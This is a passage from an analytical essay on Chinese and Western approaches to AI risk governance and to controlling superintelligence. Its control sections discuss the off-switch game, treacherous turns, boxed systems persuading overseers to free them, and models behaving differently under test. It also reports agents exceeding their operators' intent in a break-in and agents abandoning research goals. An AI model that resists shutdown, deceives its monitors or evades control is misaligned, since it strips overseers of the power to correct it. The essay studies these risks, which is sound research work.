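China may already have a way to introduce the missing tests. Its Emergency Response Law divides the handling of disasters into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and rebuilding. Officials have used this system for earthquakes, industrial accidents and epidemics. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed "artificial intelligence security" among the areas that need monitoring and prevention, and TC260's emergency guidelines for generative AI now follow the same four phases.

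Zhang and colleagues, who work at universities in China, Britain and the United States, first circulated their paper in November 2025. They take the new entry in the emergency plan to mean that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. The entry is good evidence that planners think AI could cause a national emergency, but weaker evidence about which kind. The same list includes network data security, so the planners might have been thinking of a cyberattack.

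The paper proposes fitting frontier safety policies, a method from Western laboratories, into this system. In such a policy, a company promises what it will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. For example, it might promise that if its model can give a beginner real help in making a biological weapon, it will delay release until it has added safeguards. Twelve companies worldwide had published such policies by December 2025, and California and New York have passed laws requiring them from large developers.

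In the prevention phase, Chinese companies would set their thresholds and choose safeguards for each. In the monitoring phase, they would test models regularly and watch for suspicious requests, while data centres checked for AI systems copying themselves without permission. If an emergency began, the company would cut off access to the model, and data centres could withdraw its computing power. Afterwards, investigators would look for causes without assigning blame, in the hope that staff would speak honestly, and companies would rehearse for the next incident.

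In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that offers a Chinese model for the thresholds. It sets "yellow lines" and "red lines" for hacking, biological threats and loss of control. An AI system that approaches a yellow line gets closer oversight, and one that crosses a red line may not be released or developed further. The laboratory intends the lines as an example for other developers, but following them is voluntary.

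The proposal would change little for Chinese officials, who already require assessments before release and plan for disasters in four phases. But unlike earthquakes, current models can sometimes tell that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. A threshold for loss of control is useful only if the tests reveal what the model can do. The fourth phase also depends on people still being in charge after the disaster. That is a reasonable assumption for the disasters the paper covers, which start at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, but not for the extinction that Yao and Hinton have warned about.

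Companies may also abandon their own safety policies. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that the law should require such policies, which in China would mean turning guidance into binding rules.

### Human control and political control

Some readers of these documents conclude that Chinese officials now take catastrophic risk seriously. They can point to Wang's warning about extreme loss of control, the principle added in version 2.0, version 3.0's discussion of disobedient models, and AI's place in the emergency plan, all of which date from 2025 or 2026. Wang's warning is hard to dismiss as a stock phrase because it responded to real incidents.

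Others think "controllable" mainly means that the party stays in control. Their best evidence is the binding rules, which require a company to register any model that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, however weak the model is in other respects. The Asia Society, whose analysis Zhang and colleagues cite, concludes that Chinese regulators put control of information first among the risks they recognise. Chen also puts political security first on his list.

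The OpenClaw episode suggests that officials can worry both that attackers will exploit a piece of software and that the same software will do something its user did not want. Chen criticised OpenClaw because outsiders might take over a user's device or steal data, and Wang warned that attackers could turn such agents into spies. The government's computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned that even without an attacker, OpenClaw might misunderstand its instructions and delete a user's emails or a company's production data.

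Even a government that cares only about staying in power has good reason to fear an AI that nobody can switch off, so the emphasis on political control does not show that Chinese officials are indifferent to losing control of AI. But political control does not guarantee human control, because a model could give approved answers to every political question and still resist being shut down. The assessment required before release would probably not reveal that resistance.

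The evidence best supports a difference in priority. Officials have begun to treat loss of control as a real danger, but they address it in speeches and guidance, while the binding rules for companies still deal mostly with content. Chen has called for faster work on laws covering AI research and development as well as its use. If those laws required laboratory tests for dangerous capabilities, Chinese regulators would for the first time have binding power over the risk that Wang described.

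## The view that wide use of AI matters more than reaching superintelligence first

When Chinese officials talk about developing AI, they usually mean using it in factories, hospitals and government offices. Some American scholars also think such use matters most. They expect a country to gain more from using AI widely and well than from being first to build the most capable system.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects

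Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known Western version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control, and because they expect it to change society only as fast as people and institutions change how they work. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still have large effects.

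"AI as Normal Technology" divides progress into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns the methods into products. Individuals and firms then adopt the products, which gradually spread through the economy. Invention can speed up suddenly while the later stages continue at their old pace. After Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, for example, electricity took nearly 40 years to show up clearly in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

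AI has similar delays. A program can learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, since developers could not let them learn by crashing. Office work is safer, but employees haven't written down much of what they know, so a model can't read it. Test scores can hide these problems. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which tests memorised law much more than the judgement a lawyer needs to prepare a case.

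Narayanan and Kapoor also think that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea. They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have always increased with tools. They therefore think AI should be compared with people who are using AI, and they see no useful sense in which it would be more intelligent than those people. They admit that chess is an exception, because a human partner adds almost nothing to a good program, but they expect few others. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

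This comparison assumes that the AI on the human side does what people want, which Bostrom doubts. Narayanan and Kapoor would stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power rather than rely on giving them the right goals.

### Ding's argument about national power

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the work of Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding asks why some countries overtake others during industrial revolutions. He thinks that widely spreading a general-purpose technology, one useful in nearly every industry, matters more than dominating the most important new industries, which is a common explanation. To spread a technology widely, a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to local needs, so it needs good technical education more than a few brilliant laboratories.

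One of his examples is the decades before the First World War, when Germany led the world in chemicals, especially synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading economic power without needing the best scientists. Ding attributes much of the American rise to machine tools, which cut metal parts precisely enough to be interchangeable. American manufacturers used these tools to make guns, then sewing machines, bicycles and cars, while American colleges trained many mechanical engineers in practical methods.

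Ding's theory does not automatically favour China. In earlier research he found that China was much weaker at spreading new technologies than at producing them, and he concluded that other measures exaggerated its rise.

Ding's theory rests on a small number of industrial revolutions, and AI may differ from the technologies behind them. Machine tools could not train the engineers who used them, but an AI system that could do an engineer's work might supply the skills whose scarcity has slowed the spread of other technologies. Ding is also explaining economic power over decades, while Aschenbrenner worries about a military advantage that might last only a year or two. A country that would come out ahead over decades could still be in serious danger while a rival held that advantage.

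### The AI Plus plan and Xiao Qian's essay

In August 2025 China's State Council, its cabinet, published 关于深入实施"人工智能+"行动的意见, or "Opinions on deeply implementing the 'AI Plus' initiative". The plan asks officials to bring AI into six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It sets these targets:

- By 2027, smart devices, AI agents and similar applications should have a "penetration rate" above 70%.
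- By 2030, the rate should be above 90%.
- By 2035, China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

The plan does not explain how to calculate the penetration rate, and the choice of method could make a large difference. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a finding that 40% of American adults had adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years. They point out that this counts someone who uses a chatbot once a week the same as someone who works with it all day. Similarly, a Chinese factory could help meet the target by buying smart devices without changing how it makes its goods.

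The timetable is also far shorter than Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The Chinese government can tell state-owned companies to buy AI products, so it may well achieve high adoption by 2030. But it will find it harder to make companies reorganise their work successfully, and most of the benefit of electricity came from that kind of reorganisation.

*Beyond the AI race* (2026), a China Daily essay by Xiao Qian, makes a broader case for judging AI by its use. Xiao is vice-dean of the Tsinghua governance institute that Xue Lan heads, and was one of the experts who criticised Amodei in the Global Times. Xiao argues that asking who is winning the AI race is increasingly inadequate, and that countries should also ask whether AI narrows the gap between rich and poor countries, makes the world safer, and benefits more than a handful of nations.

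Xiao distinguishes between governments that treat AI as a strategic asset, to be guarded with export controls and alliances, and those that treat it as a global public good. Xiao puts China in the second group, citing its promise of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries. This account is too favorable to China, whose minister of state security, Chen Yixin, also counts falling behind in AI as a danger.

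According to Xiao, China's first strength is an exceptional ability to turn breakthroughs into practical applications. Ding's research suggests the opposite, and Xiao gives no figures to settle the matter. Xiao's essay also differs from *AI as Normal Technology* on risk. Xiao expects the dangers of AI, including loss of control, to grow over the next decade. A person can therefore put wide use first without thinking that superintelligence is a confused idea.

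### Why open-weight models matter

Xiao's essay begins with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run and change it. A hospital can adapt one to its own records without sending them to another company, and a university in a poorer country can use one without paying an American supplier for every request. Open weights therefore reduce the cost and delay of putting a new model to use. The AI Plus plan supports open-source communities and encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to them.

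Publishing a model also suits companies that are short of chips, because many users will run it on their own hardware. Developers earn less from those users, but they gain a reputation and a large group of people who improve the model or build products with it. If businesses around the world come to depend on Chinese models, the United States will also find it harder to exclude China from the industry.

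The developers may still be interested in superintelligence. Xiao presents Kimi K3 as evidence that China has become one of the leading AI powers. A company that is behind can compete with the leader by giving away a good model.

Open-weight models also spread dangerous abilities, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already copied. Kapoor and Narayanan say in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They conclude that trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation would delay their spread by a few months at most, unless governments controlled which models anyone could release.

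Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. For example, governments could help hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software, or improve checks on orders for synthetic biological material. Limiting access to AI could still be valuable if it gave defenders a few months to repair those weaknesses. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it might help in the short run, and they admit that American governments have so far done little to build resilience.

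### What 2026 has done to the "normal technology" argument

The economy has mostly behaved as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. The journalist Derek Thompson questioned their argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) but agreed with them about jobs. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, he pointed to ordinary economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, November 2026), Lee Vinsel, who writes about technology and its history, described generative AI adoption as so normal that it was boring.

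AI research is a harder case. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The figure is Anthropic's own, and writing code is only one part of research. But the figure shows very rapid adoption in the industry where faster work could lead most directly to better AI.

In a reply that July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that his approach is correct "unless and until" something such as recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. The original essay had also left open the possibility of self-improvement, but presented gradual automation as more likely. Narayanan now takes the possibility seriously, but he denies that any laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work.

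The following month he and his colleagues published *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz et al., 2026). They gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power. The researchers who wrote the two papers reviewed the agents' work and firmly rejected both attempts.

The agents had some impressive ideas but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, and both stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When automated reviews found faults, the agents added caveats to their results instead of trying another approach.

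Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that Narayanan and Kapoor are known for arguing one side of this debate, and say they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. The result is useful mainly because the questions had no answers online and nobody could score the work automatically. Agents have progressed faster on work that is easy to check, such as making existing AI systems more efficient, and that work may need less of the judgement that was missing here.

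The researchers use Amdahl's law to explain why the remaining human work matters. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does half of a project's work 100 times as fast, the whole project goes about twice as fast. If AI does 90% of the work at that speed, the project goes about nine times as fast, and at 99% it goes about 50 times as fast. The law therefore supports a prediction of gradual progress only while people still have to do a fairly large share of the research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect further bottlenecks, such as limited computing power and slow experiments in the real world.

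Their argument about safety has held up less well. The 2025 essay said that the risks of AI arise mainly when it is deployed, not when it is developed. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, without any business having to adopt them first. Kapoor and Narayanan had already accepted in May that an attacker can cause harm before organisations adopt a technology. They were writing about people who misuse AI, whereas at Hugging Face the agents themselves went beyond what their operators intended. Better defences would help in both cases. Still, the break-in shows that AI could become dangerous quickly even if it spreads slowly through the economy.

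Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* after OpenAI released GPT-5. Some readers had accepted their view because the model disappointed them. The two found this strange, since their argument does not depend on one model's performance. By the same reasoning, one very good model would not refute it, which makes it harder to say what would prove them wrong. A sudden rise in productivity across many industries would be much stronger evidence against them.

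### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Americans who want a lead over China often assume that Beijing wants to build superintelligence first. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. If China is not racing to build superintelligence, one of the main reasons for the United States to hurry becomes weaker.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks and governance of advanced AI, argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* that China's strategy puts long-term development first, while Silicon Valley is pursuing superintelligence. The AI Plus plan is good evidence for his claim about China, because it sets targets for the use of AI but none for AGI or superintelligence. Xi also put practical applications first in his 2025 speech to the Politburo.

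However, Ó hÉigeartaigh is comparing a Chinese government strategy with the ambitions of American companies. Chinese companies have similar ambitions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business publication 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was now certain and was only a beginning. He said the final aim was a superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people. Wu had a commercial interest in saying this because Alibaba sells computing services, but the company had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and he said it would spend more.

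The state supports these companies without having clearly adopted their goal. Xi invited Liang to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs in February 2025. In April 2023, the Politburo called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), the usual Chinese term for AGI. The phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would include an ordinary chatbot, so the Politburo's call is weak evidence that the leaders wanted a machine as capable as a person.

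State spending is large but hard to interpret. A national AI investment fund set up in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan, less than a sixth of what Alibaba promised. Another state fund, for the chip industry, has 344 billion yuan. Bank of America estimated in mid-2025 that the government would provide about 400 billion yuan of China's AI investment that year, more than the large internet companies would. Much of this money goes into chips and data centres, which can be used to train a superintelligence or to run a hospital's diagnostic system. China also funds alternatives to language models, but supporting several long-term approaches is not the same as racing to reach superintelligence first.

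Chip supply limits what the companies can do. Liang said in the same 2024 interview that his problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while American companies could devote huge amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20%. It is hard to infer the companies' intentions from their behaviour, because a company with few chips will concentrate on efficient models and practical products even if it would prefer to race.

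Some Chinese companies are trying to reach AGI or superintelligence, and the state helps them, but the public evidence does not show that the government is organising a race. This should be more reassuring to people who fear a secret national project than to people who fear superintelligence itself, because a private company could also lose control of it.

The clearest sign of a state-led race would be Beijing taking scarce chips from companies that serve customers and giving them to one or two laboratories for training. That would sacrifice the goals of AI Plus to move faster at the frontier. A leadership document with a deadline for AGI or superintelligence would also be strong evidence, especially if officials' careers depended on meeting it. So would large state budgets for training frontier models, or an order to the best laboratories to stop publishing their weights and research.

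A government could hide some of these decisions, so the lack of public evidence does not rule out a secret programme. Beijing could also change its mind. The data centres and engineers it is now funding to spread AI could later help it build superintelligence, and a larger supply of chips would make that switch easier.

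## What it would take to keep superintelligence under human control

Researchers in China and the West have proposed many ways to keep a superintelligence under control. Most fall into two categories from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Capability control limits what a system can do, while motivation selection shapes its goals so that it would not cause harm even if it could.

Bostrom lists four kinds of capability control, which a hospital could apply to a powerful scheduling system. It could run the system on a computer with no outside connections, which Bostrom calls boxing. It could limit the system's information or computing power, or reward it for cooperating. It could also install a tripwire, an automatic check that shuts the system down if it tries something forbidden.

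Motivation selection also has four forms. Designers can write the rules or goals themselves, or choose goals so modest that the system has little reason to act outside its task. They can give it a procedure for working out what people would want. Or they can start with a mind whose motives are already good, such as a person's, and make it more intelligent.

Bostrom expects capability control, which limits what a system can do, only to gain time. A boxed system has to communicate with someone to be useful, and a superintelligence might persuade that person to let it out. Motivation selection, which shapes a system's goals, could last longer. But it is hard to check because of the possibility of a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop cooperating. Bengio's plan for an AI that predicts and explains without pursuing goals combines elements of both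 approaches. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, notes that many people consider the plan too idealistic.

### Russell's uncertain machine

Russell proposes a form of motivation selection that would also give a machine reason to leave its off switch working. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable the switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is turned off. He would instead give the machine the goal of satisfying human preferences and leave it uncertain what those preferences are. If a person reaches for the switch, the machine has evidence that it was about to do something the person would dislike.

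*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, analyses this idea as a simple game. The machine moves first and can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the machine off. The machine tries to get the best result for the human, and being switched off counts as zero.

Suppose the hospital's system is considering a new timetable. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the change is worth +10 to the hospital and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Its three choices have these expected values:

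- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to a well-informed manager: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The manager knows whether the timetable is good, approves it if it is, and otherwise presses the switch. Deferring lets the machine avoid the loss from a bad timetable without giving up the gain from a good one, so it does best by leaving its switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the human chooses rationally, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

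Deferring loses its advantage if the machine is certain of the timetable's value. If it is sure that the timetable is worth +10, acting and deferring both yield 10, and it can learn nothing from the manager's decision. If the manager might also press the switch by mistake, deferring becomes worse than acting, and the machine has a reason to disable the switch.

Human error matters even when the machine is unsure. Suppose the manager makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the timetable is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

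0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−20) × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

which falls below zero once *e* exceeds about 43%. Beyond that point this machine would switch itself off. A more confident machine tolerates much less error, and would respond to it by acting without permission. The table uses the same payoffs, +10 and −20, with different levels of confidence.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Error rate above which deferring is no longer best |
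|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find a similar trade-off when they model human error more realistically, with people making more mistakes when little is at stake. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. The example is uncomfortable because a superintelligence might have equally good reason to doubt the judgement of adults.

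Designers can't solve this by making the machine extremely uncertain. A machine with no idea what people want would not know which actions to propose, and the more actions it can choose from, the more usefulness it loses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the machine can learn about human preferences only from the person at the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

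Later versions of the game weaken the result further. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), only the human knows which operating system a computer is running, and only the AI assistant knows which system its file-deleting code will work on. Even with a rational human, the assistant can sometimes do best by not asking the human first. A superintelligence would often know things its overseers did not, so this case is probably closer to the one we care about. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is imperfect, a machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, but does not show that uncertainty is enough.

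All these results also assume that the machine really aims to satisfy human preferences, so Russell's proposal still depends on solving much of the alignment problem.

### Zeng Yi's co-alignment

Zeng Yi's distrust of human feedback extends to proposals like Russell's. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) group these proposals with other methods that rely on human feedback and rules. They argue that a system aligned this way would not truly adopt the values behind the rules. They also discuss an experiment in which a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised the much stronger GPT-4 and drew out much of its ability. Unlike GPT-4, a superintelligence might not accept a weaker supervisor.

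Their alternative combines two kinds of alignment. One is external oversight, in which automated tools look for places where the system's values differ from human ones, trace the cause and correct it. People make the final decision and set red lines that the system must not cross.

Intrinsic alignment is meant to give the system reasons of its own to behave well. Developers would first give it a sense of self, including an awareness of how its actions affect others, then the ability to infer what others think and feel, and finally empathy. Zeng and colleagues expect moral intuition and altruism to grow from these abilities. They compare the process to teaching a child, and want it to start while AI is still weak enough to control. Some members of the group have built agents that put others first when interests conflict, but these agents are far simpler than a superintelligence.

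The red lines and the system's understanding of people are each supposed to cover a weakness in the other. A system that understands people well can help them better, but it can also deceive them better, so Zeng and colleagues keep the red lines. Rules alone, however, might produce a system that only appears to be aligned.

Co-alignment requires people to change as well as AI. Zeng and colleagues expect AGI and superintelligence to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. Humans would learn to respect AI's privacy and avoid discriminating against it, while AI would accept principles such as altruism, safety and constraints on its own behaviour. Zeng and colleagues admit that even this would not guarantee harmony, and that a failure by either side would ruin the arrangement.

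The two-way adjustment makes it hard to tell success from failure. A persuasive system could gradually lead its overseers to approve of whatever it did, and both sides' values would then match. The red lines could prevent this if they stayed fixed, but Zeng and colleagues also want the AI to redraw its own safety boundaries as human values change. They do not explain who would decide whether a change in human values was an improvement.

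Zeng's institute also does more conventional work. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests for the risks of frontier AI. Zeng is one of its lead authors.

### The AI-45° Law and its red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory's best-known proposal is that AI's capability and safety should improve at the same rate. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) represents this as a 45-degree line on a chart with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. The paper argues that the field is now far below the line and calls the result "crippled AI", meaning systems that are powerful but fragile.

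The law allows some deviation. *R²AI* (2025), a later paper on the same idea, says that short dips below the line are tolerable but long ones raise the risk of catastrophe. It adds that rising above the line may also be a mistake, because too much caution may hold back innovation. Russell's demand for evidence of safety in advance is stricter.

A 45-degree angle is meaningful only if the two axes use comparable units, and Yang and colleagues do not provide any. If a model's mathematics score doubles, nobody can calculate how much safer the model must become. The "law" is therefore a principle that developers could interpret very loosely, though it clearly implies that work on capability must wait if safety research stalls for long.

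Yang and colleagues propose three layers of technical work to stay near the line. Developers would first train models on examples of human values, then make the models' reasoning something people can inspect and interrupt, and finally teach the models to reflect on their choices and on what would have happened had they chosen differently. Some of these safeguards would be built into the system and others would check it from outside, which roughly matches Bostrom's division.

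The laboratory has tried to show that safety and capability can rise together. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning with several automatic checkers to guide it, and reports gains in both. This is useful evidence that the two goals need not conflict in current models, although the developers ran the project to demonstrate their own principle.

The yellow and red lines in the laboratory's risk framework make the principle more practical. Zhang and colleagues say developers should predict a model's abilities before building it, test it before release and monitor it afterwards. One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and the framework lists sets of test questions that measure relevant knowledge.

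In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory applied the framework to leading models. No model crossed a red line in any of seven areas, and none crossed even a yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Those results predate the harder hacking scenarios that the laboratory published in February 2026 in an updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). The update also examines agents that go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools. Such an agent might become a rather different system after it passes a test.

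The method is international. Yang and colleagues take their five red lines, which include deception and self-replication, from a statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They describe the yellow line as an addition to policies such as Anthropic's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers' safety frameworks are similar but differ in where they set thresholds and how often they test. In November 2026, Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, published a *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) for models that anyone can download.

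### Zhu's machines with values, and Zhao's warning against them

Zhu Song-Chun directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). The institute compares today's language models to parrots, which imitate, and true AGI to a crow, which works out how to get what it needs. Zhu therefore thinks a general intelligence must have values of its own. His main example is TongTong, a virtual little girl he describes in ICLR's *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*. She lives in a simulated world and makes plans based on her own desires and goals.

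Zhu and his colleagues describe such an agent by its cognitive architecture (C), the functions behind its skills (U) and its values (V). *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains how an agent can explore new kinds of value, which lead it to learn new skills and update its cognitive model. The paper compares finding where this process settles to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a computer program will ever stop.

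The values TongTong ends up with are crucial to the control problem. Designers can choose her first desires, but if she acquires others, her original values may not predict her later ones. In 2022 Zhu's group also built something closer to Russell's idea, robots that inferred a user's values in real time through two-way communication, as reported in Science and Technology Daily's *Fostering Robots' Value Alignment with Humans* (2022). A machine that adjusts to its user's values is easier to reconcile with human control than one that develops its own.

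Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would consider much of this programme dangerous. In *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* (2019), he argues that the threat comes from self-consciousness rather than capability. A machine that could reflect on its own system could rewrite its rules, especially if it invented a language as powerful as a human one. He thinks AI would be most dangerous if it learned human desires, emotions and values, because these are the source of all hostility. Zeng, by contrast, sees some of the same qualities as the foundation of safety.

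Zhao's remedies are mostly forms of capability control. Ding reports that Zhao wants a device that would destroy an AI system if it tried to change its own program. He also wants abundant energy, so that people and superintelligence would not have to compete for it. *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Zhou's review of Zhao's 2022 book, also describes a political remedy. Zhao would give a world authority the power to restrain dangerous projects, based on the old Chinese idea of *tianxia* (天下), "all under heaven".

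The self-destruct device is a tripwire in Bostrom's sense, with the usual weakness that a system clever enough to rewrite itself might find and disable it first. The system might also avoid triggering it by building a successor instead of changing its own program. Abundant energy would remove one cause of conflict only if the system's goals had a limit. A machine that calculates digits of pi, for example, could always use more energy.

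### Does the West seek control and China harmony?

Some commentators attribute such differences to civilisation. In an Asia Times column, Jan Krikke traces Western calls for a moratorium to long-standing guilt about unrestrained innovation, and Chinese calm to Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist traditions in which intelligence is part of nature and not humanity's rival. Noema's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar argument about traditions in which people are not above nature.

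Western and Chinese proposals overlap. Zhao's self-destruct device is as strict a control as any Western researcher has suggested, and the Shanghai framework would halt a model at a red line. On the Western side, Hinton wants superintelligence to care for us. He argues in TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* that maternal instincts are the best protection. Zeng and colleagues trace morality to the care that mammals give their young, an account they take from the Western philosopher Patricia Churchland.

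Chinese philosophers can also argue for harmony between people and AI without drawing on Chinese tradition. In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, Wang and Ma use evolutionary theory, game theory and a Western theory of consciousness to argue that the two could live together harmoniously. In *The “Possibility” and “Oughtness” of AI Development*, Wang and Zhang use traditional principles such as letting the Way govern technique (以道驭术) and following nature (顺应自然) to argue that people should not build everything they can. Even the Noema essay describes Confucian scholars as the most alarmed about some technologies, such as robots that care for the elderly, because they threaten family duties.

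Tradition has some influence on how Zeng and Zhu explain their ideas. Both cite Wang Yangming, a Confucian philosopher of the Ming dynasty who located moral knowledge in the mind. Zeng and colleagues use his teaching to suggest that an AI has neither good nor evil in it before training, and acquires both from human data. Zhu uses Wang's idea of the "heart" for a machine's value system, according to CGTN's *Chinese philosophy aligns well with development of AI* (2023). Someone who believes people cultivate virtue from within may find intrinsic alignment more natural than a list of rules. But Zeng and colleagues rely just as much on Descartes for their claim that thinking requires a self.

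Institutions and interests probably explain more about which safeguards people choose. Shanghai AI Laboratory both develops models and studies their safety, so it benefits from a principle that lets it continue both. Anthropic is in a similar position and also chose thresholds. Zhu founded BIGAI to pursue an alternative to large language models, and he wants China to seek theoretical breakthroughs instead of following Western paths (Cai 2025, *‘Giving machines a heart’*). A distinctively Chinese philosophy of AI supports his case, and his institute would benefit if officials were persuaded, though he may also be entirely sincere.

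Zhao and Zeng disagree about whether teaching a machine human values would save people or endanger them, and they disagree as deeply as any Chinese and Western researchers do. If Confucian or Daoist ideas were decisive, we would expect thinkers who share them to roughly agree.

### What could decide between the proposals

Researchers could test part of Russell's proposal on current models by telling a model how often its overseer makes mistakes, then varying the model's confidence and how much more it knows than the overseer. The off-switch game predicts that the model will defer less as its confidence grows. If a model with realistic uncertainty still accepted correction when it knew far more than its overseer, the proposal would look stronger than it does from the mathematics alone.

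Zeng and Zhao make nearly opposite predictions, so one experiment could help test both. Researchers would take two copies of the same model and train one in self-awareness, perspective-taking and empathy, while restricting the other with rules and monitoring. Both would then be given chances to benefit from deceiving people, in situations they could not distinguish from real use. Zeng should expect the first copy to deceive less, and Zhao should expect it to be more dangerous. If the first copy behaved better only when it thought someone was watching, that would be strong evidence that it had learned to imitate empathy.

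Testing Zhu's approach would mean measuring whether an agent's values settle over a long period and stay close to what its designers intended. A proof that they must do so would be even better. Once the Shanghai laboratory published a scale for safety, outsiders could check whether models near the 45° line cause fewer serious incidents than models below it. If a model stayed below every yellow line in testing and then escaped its operators' control, that would be strong evidence against the thresholds.

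None of these experiments would involve a system that surpasses all its overseers. The closest substitute is to plant a hidden goal in a model, have a weaker model supervise it, and then widen the capability gap between them. If the supervisor stopped finding the goal at a certain gap, developers would know roughly where they could no longer rely on oversight and would need either to limit capability or to prove that the design was safe.

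## Whether a race to superintelligence can be won

Even if researchers learn to control a superintelligence, governments will disagree about how much the first country to build one would gain. The largest possible gain is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world. A country with such a lead could, for example, force all other countries to shut down their AI programmes. People who expect this have equally strong reasons to race and to stop anyone else from winning.

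### What a decisive advantage would require

For one side to win, its lead would have to grow quickly, which might happen once AI did most AI research. If research then ran ten times as fast as it does now, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. But if Naam is right that each gain is harder than the last, the leader would slow down first and the rival could catch up.

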